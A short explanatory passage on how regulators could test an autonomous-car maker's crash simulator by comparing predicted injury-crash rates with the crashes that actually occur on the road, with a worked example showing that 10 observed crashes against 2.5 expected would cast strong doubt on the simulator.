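Regulators could also check the simulator by comparing its predictions with real crashes. Suppose a manufacturer's simulated tests predict 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and the cars then have 10 in their first 5 million miles on the road instead of the expected 2.5. If the prediction were right, the chance of 10 or more crashes would be less than one in a thousand. The regulator would have good reason to doubt the simulator and ask for new evidence before the company put more cars on the road.
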